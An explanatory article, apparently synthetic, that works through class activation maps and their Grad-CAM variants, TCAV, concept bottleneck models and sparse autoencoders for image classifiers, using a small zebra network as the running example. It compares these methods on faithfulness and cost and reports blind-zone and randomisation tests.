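# Class activation maps, TCAV, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders for image classifiers: what each explains and what each costs

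## How an image classifier works and what an explanation of it can say

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Nearly all good ones have been neural networks since 2012, when a deep neural network first won the ImageNet recognition contest. Such a network learns from labelled examples which features of the pixels to rely on, which makes it work well but also makes its decisions hard to follow. ResNet50, a standard network, has 25 million adjustable numbers and the larger ViT-H has 632 million, according to Fel's *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), far too many for a person to find the reason for a decision by reading them.

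Four families of methods try to explain an image classifier's decisions. Class activation maps show which parts of an image counted towards a class. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures whether a class depends on a chosen concept, which is a property that a person can name and recognise in an image, such as "striped". Concept bottleneck models are classifiers built to decide using only a list of named concepts. Sparse autoencoders, and the older sparse coding they build on, are used to search a network's internal numbers for concepts that nobody named beforehand.

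### From pixels to a score

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each layer of a convolutional network slides a set of small filters across the grid. A filter is a small block of weights. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a filter with a weight of +1 to the left of a weight of −1 gives zero on a plain wall, where neighbouring pixels cancel, and a large number where a bright pixel sits to the left of a dark one. Each filter, or channel, therefore produces its own grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs.

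Pooling layers shrink the maps, so later filters cover more of the picture and can respond to larger things, such as a wheel or a head. By the last convolutional layer, the maps are coarse and there are many of them. In the networks used in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), that layer had 1,024 feature maps of about 14 × 14 cells each.

In their design, global average pooling then replaces each feature map with its average, leaving one number per channel. The last part of the classifier, the head, turns those numbers into scores. A linear head does nothing more than weight and add: for class $c$ it computes

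$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the pooled value of channel $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that training has given that channel for that class. The raw score $S_c$ is the logit. A final step, the softmax, turns all the logits into probabilities by taking $e^{S_c}$ for each class and dividing by the total.

A network small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to grass, and that each feature map has only four cells. A photograph with a zebra in the upper left and grass along the bottom produces

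$$\text{stripe} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{grass} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each map adds up to 4 and averages 1, so the pooled values are (1, 1). For the class "zebra", the head gives stripes a weight of 2 and grass a weight of 0.5, so the zebra logit is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. If the only other class were "horse", with a logit of 0.5, the softmax would give "zebra" a probability of about 0.88. Methods that explain a class usually start from its logit, because the probability also changes when another class's logit changes.

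(A small trap for anyone who goes back to the original: Zhou and colleagues describe the pooling step as an average but write it as a sum. The difference is a constant factor, four in this case, which the weights can absorb. Sums of (4, 4) with weights of 0.5 and 0.125 also give 2.5.)

The zebra network is unrealistic in that its channels have names. A trained network's channels are only numbered, so finding out what each one responds to is a large part of explaining the network.

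### Activations, directions and gradients

An image's activation at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer computes for it. The list's length depends on the layer and on which of its values are included. After pooling, the zebra photograph has the activation (1, 1). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, flattens a whole convolutional layer into one list, which would have eight entries here. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) takes all the channels at a single location, which gives (4, 0) for the upper left cell and (0, 2) for each of the lower ones.

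An activation is a point in activation space, with its values as coordinates. For the pooled zebra network, that space is a plane with a stripe axis and a grass axis. For Zhou's networks, it has 1,024 dimensions. Moving in a given direction changes the channels in fixed proportions. The direction (1, 0) means more stripe and the same amount of grass, while (0.8, 0.6) means more of both, with stripe increasing more than grass.

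Directions that combine several channels matter because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. Kim, Han and Kwak attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so a concept rarely lines up with one channel and usually lies along a combination of several. TCAV's concept vectors and a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries are both directions of this kind.

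The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit rises as each entry of the activation rises. For the pooled zebra network, it is (2, 0.5), the head's weights. The rate along a direction is found by multiplying the gradient and the direction entry by entry and adding the results, so along (0.8, 0.6) the zebra logit rises at 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.9 per unit step. The gradient is the same for every image when the head is linear, but it generally changes from image to image when nonlinear layers lie between the activation and the logit.

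The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's gradient from its contribution, which are easy to confuse. A feature's contribution is its weight times its value. In the zebra photograph, the contributions are 2 and 0.5, the same as the gradient, but only because both pooled values are 1. For a zebra on sand, with pooled values (1, 0), the logit is 2 and grass contributes nothing to it, yet the gradient for grass is still 0.5. The contribution measures how much grass raised the logit in this image, while the gradient measures how much adding grass would have raised it. Quite a few disagreements between explanation methods arise because the methods measure different ones of these two quantities.

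### Vision transformers

The other common design, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 × 16. A linear layer turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. Layers of self-attention then update each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. One extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch but gathers information from the rest. The head computes the logits from the class token's final state. Once the network has been adapted to a particular task, the head is a single linear layer.

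Most of the vocabulary carries over to transformers, where a patch's token serves as the activation at one location. But a token deep in a transformer may depend on pixels far from its own patch. Fel points out that a filter smaller than the image never combines the top left and bottom right pixels in a single step, whereas attention can do so in its first layer. And because the head uses the class token instead of an average over locations, the logit no longer splits neatly into a sum over the image.

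### Four questions about one decision

Someone who sees a zebra logit of 2.5 might want to know where in the image the evidence lies. Class activation maps address this, usually with a heat map, an overlay that marks image regions by their supposed importance for a class. For the zebra photograph, the map places the evidence mostly in the upper left.

Knowing where a classifier found its evidence may explain little about its decision. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of classifying bird species. Heat maps tend to highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical and don't show the useful information, which is whether colour, texture or the shape of some part determined the classification. The zebra network has the same problem, because its upper left cell would be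 just as bright if the channel responded to manes.

A second question is whether a particular concept matters to the classifier. TCAV takes a concept that the user defines with example images, finds a direction for it in activation space and measures whether moving in that direction raises the class's logit. Kim and colleagues used it to measure how sensitive the "zebra" logit is to stripes. TCAV covers only the concepts that somebody thought to test. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that, in practice, the relevant cues may be local, entangled with one another or unknown in advance.

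One can also ask which concepts the decision passes through. For an ordinary network there may be no clear answer, but concept bottleneck models are built to have one. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one part of the network to turn an image into scores for named concepts and another to make the prediction from those scores alone. Their motivating example is a radiologist who wants to know whether the model would still predict severe arthritis without the bone spur. With a bottleneck model, she can intervene by setting the bone spur score to zero and checking the new prediction. If the two pooled values of the zebra network were concept scores, setting "stripe" to zero would lower the logit from 2.5 to 0.5.

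Sparse autoencoders address the remaining question of which concepts the network has formed on its own, including any that nobody expected. They don't need a list of concepts in advance, but someone has to work out afterwards what each discovered direction stands for.

Other authors group these methods differently. Fel contrasts "where" with "what", and Kim, Han and Kwak add "how", for how evidence builds up from layer to layer. In *xAI-CV*, Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) assign each family its own question, such as "Where does the model look?" for heat maps. "What" seems too broad here. It would cover TCAV, bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders, yet a positive TCAV result for stripes doesn't rule out that the class also depends on ten other concepts that nobody tested.

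A network may also have formed a concept that it does not use for a given class. If the zebra network had a third channel that responded to sky, with a head weight of zero, sky would be detectable in the activations, but the zebra logit would not depend on it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, report this as a known weakness of probing, which means training a separate classifier to detect a concept in a network's activations. The probe may pick up a correlation that the network does not use.

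### When the explanation comes in, and how far it reaches

A post-hoc method explains a trained classifier without changing how it classifies images, while an intrinsic method makes the explanation part of the classification. TCAV and sparse autoencoders are post-hoc, and concept bottleneck models are intrinsic. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes another intrinsic design, the prototype network, which scores a class by how closely patches of the image resemble typical patches from the training images.

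Class activation maps also count as post-hoc, though not strictly, because Zhou and colleagues had to alter the classifiers slightly before they could draw the maps. They replaced the final layers of several well-known networks with average pooling and retrained the networks.

The case for post-hoc methods is mostly practical. Kim and colleagues note that replacing a model that already works well takes a lot of effort. The case for intrinsic methods is that the explanation is part of the computation, so it should be accurate. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models, insist that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. They give the example of attention weights, which researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them.

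Explanations also differ in how many images they cover. A local explanation covers the prediction for one image, while a global one describes a trend across many, such as a whole class. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats these as the two ends of a range. A heat map is local. Kim and colleagues imagine heat maps of two cats, with the ears brighter in one of them. To judge from such maps how important ears are for "cat", the user has to look through many pictures and form an impression. A TCAV score is global, since it is the fraction of a class's images for which the concept pushes the logit up. Concept bottleneck models provide both local and global information, with concept scores for each image and, if the head is linear, one set of head weights for all images. Sparse autoencoders also provide both, since all images share one dictionary of directions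 and each image has its own short list of active entries.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Two networks can give the same score for different reasons. If we swap the head weights of the zebra network, so that stripes count 0.5 and grass counts 2, the photograph still scores 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2.5. A heat map that highlights the animal would look right to almost anyone for either network, but it would be badly wrong for the swapped one, because four fifths of that network's score comes from the grass.

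Such a map is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Their distinction applies to images as well as text. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who trusts one while weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

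Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

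A more direct test, called erasure, removes what the explanation marks as important and measures the change in the score. Setting the stripe map to zero lowers the original zebra network's score from 2.5 to 0.5 but the swapped network's only to 2, so the test distinguishes two networks that visual inspection could not. Results on real networks are less clear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models, and it calls their validation an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg would not use a yes-or-no verdict at all. An explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

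### What an explanation costs

These methods can require computing, labels and people's time, and some can reduce accuracy. A class activation map needs little beyond one ordinary run of the network. TCAV needs example images for every concept, although a few dozen may be enough. Concept bottleneck models in their original form need concept labels throughout the training data, a burden that *ConEx* (2026) describes as extensive, and Nguyen and colleagues add that forcing all the information through a bottleneck can lower accuracy. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained, though without concept labels, and then someone has to look at the images that activate each direction and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

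## Class activation maps: showing where the evidence for a class lies

A class activation map, or CAM, divides a class's logit among the cells of the last feature maps. Laid over the image as a heat map, it shows how much each part of the image contributed to the logit. For the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted, computing the map only requires changing the order of two sums.

### Dividing the logit among the cells

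The head of such a network averages each feature map before it weights and adds the channels. It makes no difference if the weighting and adding happen first, cell by cell, and the averaging comes last. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of cells and $b_c$ for the bias, a constant that many heads add to the logit. Then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big) + b_c.$$

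The part in brackets is the class activation map, $M_c(i,j)$. Its mean is the logit, apart from the bias, which belongs to no location. For the zebra photograph, with weights of 2 for stripes and 0.5 for grass,

$$M_{\text{zebra}} = 2\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the mean is 10 / 4 = 2.5, the zebra logit. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, because it had little or no effect on classification. They also pool by summing, so in their version the map's sum equals the logit.

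Every class has its own map. Suppose the head's weights for "horse" are −0.5 for stripes and 1 for grass, which gives the horse logit of 0.5. The horse map is then

$$M_{\text{horse}} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative cell marks evidence against the class: stripes make "horse" less likely.

Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image to lay it over the photograph, which makes it inexact. The logit divides exactly among the map's cells, but each cell's value depends on every pixel that can affect it through the earlier filters, usually a much larger area than the block the cell covers in the overlay. Mucsányi and colleagues call the step from cells to pixels "a huge leap of trust", although they add that convolutional networks keep information roughly in place.

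The other limitation is that the derivation needs average pooling followed by a single linear layer. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild older networks to fit, which made them less accurate. GoogLeNet's error rate on ImageNet rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two extra convolutional layers. Many later networks need no rebuilding. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that ResNets and DenseNets already end in average pooling and one linear layer.

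### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of weights

If several layers lie between the feature maps and the logit, there is no single weight $w_k^c$ to use. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) replaces it with a gradient, which exists for any network with a differentiable output. The method has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of the logit, $\partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, for every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one.
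2. Average the gradient over the cells of each map to get one weight per channel: $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Add up the feature maps with these weights: $\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k$.
4. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

On a network that averages its feature maps, the first three steps reproduce the original map. Each cell makes up $1/Z$ of its channel's average, so raising $A^k_{ij}$ by one unit raises the average by $1/Z$ and the logit by $w_k^c / Z$. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c / Z$ in every cell, and so is its average. Hence

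$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\,M_c(i,j).$$

The factor $1/Z$ is the same everywhere, so it cancels out when the software rescales the map for display. In the zebra network, the gradients are 0.5 for stripes and 0.125 for grass. The Grad-CAM map, written row by row, is (2, 0; 0.25, 0.25), which is a quarter of the original in every cell.

The match can fail at step 4, which removes negative values. Grad-CAM's horse map is (0, 0; 0.5, 0.5), which omits the stripes that count against "horse", and its values no longer add up to the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image. They tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the brightest region, and keeping the negative values raised the error rate on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. The step therefore helps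 locate objects, but it hides the evidence against a class. They also describe a version that shows only this evidence by flipping the sign of the gradient. For "horse", only the upper left cell would light up.

In 2016 the main evidence that Grad-CAM was faithful came from a comparison with occlusion maps. Selvaraju and colleagues made these maps by covering each image one patch at a time and recording how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps averaged 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the regions. Neither figure is high, and the gap between them is hard to interpret. The two formulas agree on an averaging network except for negative values, but CAM needs a modified network, so the gap may come as much from the networks as from the methods.

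### Other ways to set the weights

Most later methods keep the weighted sum and change the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that introduce, refine or analyse such methods. Most of the papers differ in how they choose the weights, which layer they use and how they test the result.

Grad-CAM++ responds to a weakness of plain averaging. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, imagine three feature maps of 80 cells that detect different parts of an object. The maps are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells, and the gradient is 1 wherever they are active. Grad-CAM weights them 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears, though nothing suggests it matters less. The same happens to the smaller of two dogs in a picture. Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives each cell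 its own coefficient, built from second and third derivatives. Since a network made of linear layers and ReLUs has no useful higher derivatives, the method differentiates $e^{S_c}$ instead of $S_c$. With $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of the logit in channel $k$, the weight then simplifies, up to a factor common to all channels, to

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\max(g_{ij}, 0)}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}.$$

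For the three imaginary maps, this gives about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.5, which are much more even. But the formula differs from the original CAM on averaging networks, where CAM divides the logit exactly.

Score-CAM avoids gradients altogether. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and can be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. In one of their examples, the feature map with the largest gradient weight raised the class score least when they showed the network only the region it covered. Their method enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it. If $H_k$ is that mask, $X$ the image and $X_b$ a blank one, channel $k$ scores

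$$C_k = S_c(X \circ H_k) - S_c(X_b),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A softmax over the channels turns these scores into weights.

The softmax's outputs are always positive, so a channel that lowers the class score still adds heat to the map. If the masks isolated the two patterns perfectly and a blank image scored zero, the horse weights would be 0.18 for stripes and 0.82 for grass, and the striped cell would show heat in the horse map even though stripes lower the horse score.

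Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet images by keeping only the half of the pixels that each map marked as most important. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The difference is large, but the test closely resembles the masking that Score-CAM uses to set its weights.

Ablation-CAM instead removes each feature map in turn. Eshghi and colleagues describe the weight as the resulting change in score, $S_c - S_c^{(-k)}$, where $S_c^{(-k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. With a linear head, this equals the channel's contribution, $w_k^c F_k$, whereas Grad-CAM uses the contribution's gradient. Ablation-CAM then multiplies the contribution by the activation again to form the map, so channels with high average activations count for more than in the original CAM. Both methods run the network again for many channels, so they are slower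 than Grad-CAM.

HiResCAM and LayerCAM drop the idea of one weight per channel. HiResCAM, from Draelos and Carin, multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own cell and adds up the channels:

$$L_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

Suppose one channel has the value 4 in both the upper left and the lower right cell, and the head weights those two cells by 1 and 0.5 and ignores the others. The logit is 4 + 2 = 6. HiResCAM assigns 4 to the first cell and 2 to the second, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four cells to 0.375 and assigns 1.5 to both. If the second weight were zero, Grad-CAM would still highlight the second cell, even though the network did not use it. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, applied to the last convolutional layer, divides the logit exactly among the cells for any network that ends in one linear layer, whether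 or not it averages first. For networks that average, HiResCAM is identical to CAM up to the factor $1/Z$. With more layers on top, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has such a guarantee.

LayerCAM uses the same product but keeps only positive gradients. Because each location has its own gradient, LayerCAM can also work in earlier layers, which give finer maps, and combine maps from several layers. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation*, a 2026 application paper, recommends LayerCAM over Grad-CAM for small or subtle features.

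Finer-CAM changes what the map explains. Much of what makes a bird look like a blue grosbeak also makes it look like a grandala, another blue bird, so the ordinary maps for the two species are nearly identical. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, take the gradient of a difference between logits, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to discount what the two share. The weights become

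$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

By default $\gamma$ is 0.6, and the final map averages over the three most similar classes. The method needs only the head's weights for the grandala class, not a picture of the bird. In the grosbeak photograph, the heat moves from the body to the wings, where the species differ.

In the zebra network, comparing "zebra" with "horse" gives stripes a weight of 0.575 and grass a weight of −0.025. The grass disappears from the map because it raises the horse logit more than it raises the zebra logit.

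Zhang and colleagues report that the share of heat inside the box around the bird rose from 0.582 to 0.629 when they added this comparison to Grad-CAM. On a set of car models, the share rose only from 0.561 to 0.565. Heat inside the box shows only that the map agrees with the object's position. If the classifier relies on the background, a faithful map may put much of its heat outside the box.

The table applies each rule to the zebra photograph, with the same assumptions about Score-CAM's masks as before. The last column gives the heat in each grass cell as a fraction of the heat in the striped cell.

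| Method | Stripe weight | Grass weight | Relative heat on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, LayerCAM | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Ablation-CAM | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score-CAM | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Finer-CAM, against "horse" | 0.575 | −0.025 | 0 |

The methods agree this well because the head is linear and both channels have the same average. They can disagree more on real networks, and nobody has settled which rule is best. Eshghi and colleagues find that none combines faithfulness, fine resolution and low compute on every kind of network. They still consider Grad-CAM and its relatives the most convenient tools for a first look. They report that recent work is moving towards comparing classes, combining several layers and making maps for transformers. Some new methods also use a second large model to sharpen the outlines,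 so part of the map reflects that model rather than the classifier.

The methods are hard to rank because researchers test them with different layers, image sizes, thresholds and measures. Eshghi and colleagues want every paper to include a short card listing these choices. Many of the 57 papers also use the maps to teach programs to outline objects, rather than to explain a classifier. In an image of a train, a map used for outlining should cover the whole train, as Draelos and Carin note, but an explanation should highlight the tracks if the classifier used them to recognise the train.

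### Which property of the region mattered

All these methods add up the channels in each cell, so the result doesn't show how much each channel contributed. Keeping the channels separate would not help much in a real network, because its channels aren't labeled with what they detect.

When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a picture of a tiger cat, it easily located the cat, but the coarse map did not show why the network had chosen "tiger cat" over other kinds of cat. They therefore multiplied it by a pixel-level map made with guided backpropagation, and the product highlighted stripes, pointed ears and eyes. The viewer still has to decide which of these features mattered, and whether their colour or their shape did. The sharper map may also be untrustworthy. Draelos and Carin cite tests in which such combined maps still looked convincing after the testers had randomised the network's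 parameters.

In practice, people use outside knowledge to interpret the maps. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles but could not show which property of a face mattered. The researchers inferred that the network was using gender because its mistakes included labelling female doctors as nurses, and because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training images by gender, accuracy rose to 90%.

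Zhang and colleagues try to automatically name the trait a classifier is using. They use CLIP, a model trained on images with text that can score how well a phrase fits an image, to draw a map for a phrase such as "red epaulets". If that map covers the same area as the classifier's map, the classifier may be using that trait. This narrows the possibilities, but two traits of the same patch of feathers would produce the same overlap.

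### Moving the method to vision transformers

A vision transformer has no feature maps, so Grad-CAM requires a substitute for them. A common choice is to take the tokens at some layer, discard the class token, arrange the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid, and treat each dimension of the token vectors as a channel. The Grad-CAM formula then applies as before.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list the decisions that recipe leaves unstated. Users must choose a layer and where in that layer to take the numbers. The paper identifies six places, including the tokens before self-attention, the tokens after it, and the attention matrix, which records how strongly each token draws on every other. The weights can come from the gradient at the class token or from the average over the patch tokens. Self-attention also runs in several parallel heads (unrelated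 to the classifier's head), and the result depends on whether the software combines them before or after it removes negative values. For models that also handle text, users must choose a target, such as the score for a match between image and caption.

In ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, the choice of twelve layers, six places in each layer and two kinds of weighting alone gives 144 possible maps, and a paper could call any of them "Grad-CAM". Some combinations fail whatever the image. The classifier's head uses only the class token, so the patch tokens no longer affect the logit after the last round of attention. Their gradients are zero there, and a map weighted by those gradients is blank. Other combinations gave conflicting maps for the same photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

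Wall and colleagues read 175 papers, collected through a search in April 2026, that had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Most did not fully explain how they had made their maps. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on one from earlier work, and these contained 13 different adaptations. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 18 cited a transformer version without saying whether they had used it, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing on the subject. The sample came from three publication sources, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

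The consequences are limited for most of them, since 135 of the 175 used the maps only as illustrations. The other 40 used the maps as part of a method or for measurement, where an unreported choice can change the results.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) shows how much the choice of layers alone can matter. Its method, BiCAM, combines attention with gradients, adds up the maps from several layers, and keeps the negative values. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" is the reverse. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 images, the overlap between the map and the object's outline was 0.37 with the last eight of twelve layers, 0.28 with all twelve, and 0.15 with only the last one. Su and Luo chose the last eight, although all twelve did slightly better (0.475 to 0.463) on their test of faithfulness,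 which removes patches in order of supposed importance and tracks the prediction.

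## When a heat map marks regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM uses a single weight per channel, which causes no error when the head averages the feature maps. But some classifiers, including the widely used VGG networks, give each cell of each feature map its own weight in the next layer. Grad-CAM averages those weights, so its map can show heat in regions that contributed nothing to the logit.

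### Averaging weights that differ by location

Suppose the zebra network keeps its two feature maps but loses its pooling layer. The new head weights stripes equally everywhere, but it counts grass only in the upper half of the picture:

$$w_{\text{stripe}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_{\text{grass}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the photograph, all the grass is at the bottom, where its weight is zero. Multiplying each activation by the weight for its own cell and adding the two channels gives the true contributions, which Grad-CAM should reproduce:

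$$\text{true} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit is 4, and all of it comes from the zebra. Grad-CAM averages the grass weights to (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, the same average as the stripe weights, so it adds the two feature maps. This puts half of its heat on grass that had no effect on the score.

Grad-CAM can also get the sign wrong. If the grass weights were 3 in the upper cells and −1 in the lower ones, the average would still be 1 and the Grad-CAM map would look the same. But the grass would now lower the logit from 4 to 0, so the map would show evidence against the class as evidence for it. Draelos and Carin trace both errors to the averaging step, after which each channel can add only a scaled copy of its own feature map. They also give an example in which Grad-CAM's map suggests that a network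 recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that other parts of the picture also contributed.

HiResCAM returns the true contributions here because it keeps a separate gradient for each cell. The gradient of a linear layer is the layer's weights, so multiplying the gradients by the activations gives exactly the terms that the layer adds up to make the logit, apart from the bias. The guarantee therefore requires feature maps from the last convolutional layer and a single linear layer after them. In a ResNet, the averaging error can appear only when the map comes from an earlier layer, where HiResCAM has no guarantee either.

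### A classifier with a blind zone

It is hard to prove that a real network did not use a region, so Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of the image. They took a version of VGG16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer. The remaining cells still depend on some pixels below them, so the network loses a smaller share of the image than of the feature maps. It cannot use the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image.

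The network still classified images reasonably well. Its first choice was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the blind zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the drop was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

They then made 100 composite pictures, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the blind strip. Nothing in the strip can change the logit, so a faithful map is blank there. They measured the strip's share of each map's norm (the square root of the sum of the map's squared values).

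| Method | Share of the map's norm in the blind strip |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% |

An even map would score 49% by this measure, although the strip is only 24% of the image, because the figures are not shares of the heat itself. Grad-CAM is therefore much better than an even map, while Eigen-CAM, another variant, is no better. A second set of 100 pictures, made with an image generator, gave similar results.

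Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, but they do not do much better than Grad-CAM, which suggests that gradients are not the main problem. All the failing methods give each channel a single weight. So if a channel responds to fur and helps the classification in the upper part of the picture, the map also highlights fur in the blind strip.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also study a simple untrained network with random weights, more than 20 filters and a head with no connection to the lower half of the image. They prove that, on average, Grad-CAM gives positive heat to any patch that is not completely black, including patches in the lower half. This happens because the weighted sums are as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero, which makes the average positive.

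HiResCAM makes a different error on the blind-zone network. It correctly gives no heat to the bottom nine rows of cells, but enlarging the map makes those rows cover 61% of the image. As a result, more than a third of the image looks irrelevant even though its pixels can affect the logit through filters that reach down from the cells above.

### Randomising the network

Most classifiers have no known blind zone, so researchers also need checks that work on any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One check replaces the network's weights with random numbers and draws the map again. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing what it learned. The researchers randomise either each layer separately or layers cumulatively, from the last back towards the input. The other check, as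 Mucsányi and colleagues describe it, trains a network on randomly assigned labels. This network learns nothing meaningful about the original classes, so its maps should not highlight the features that distinguish them.

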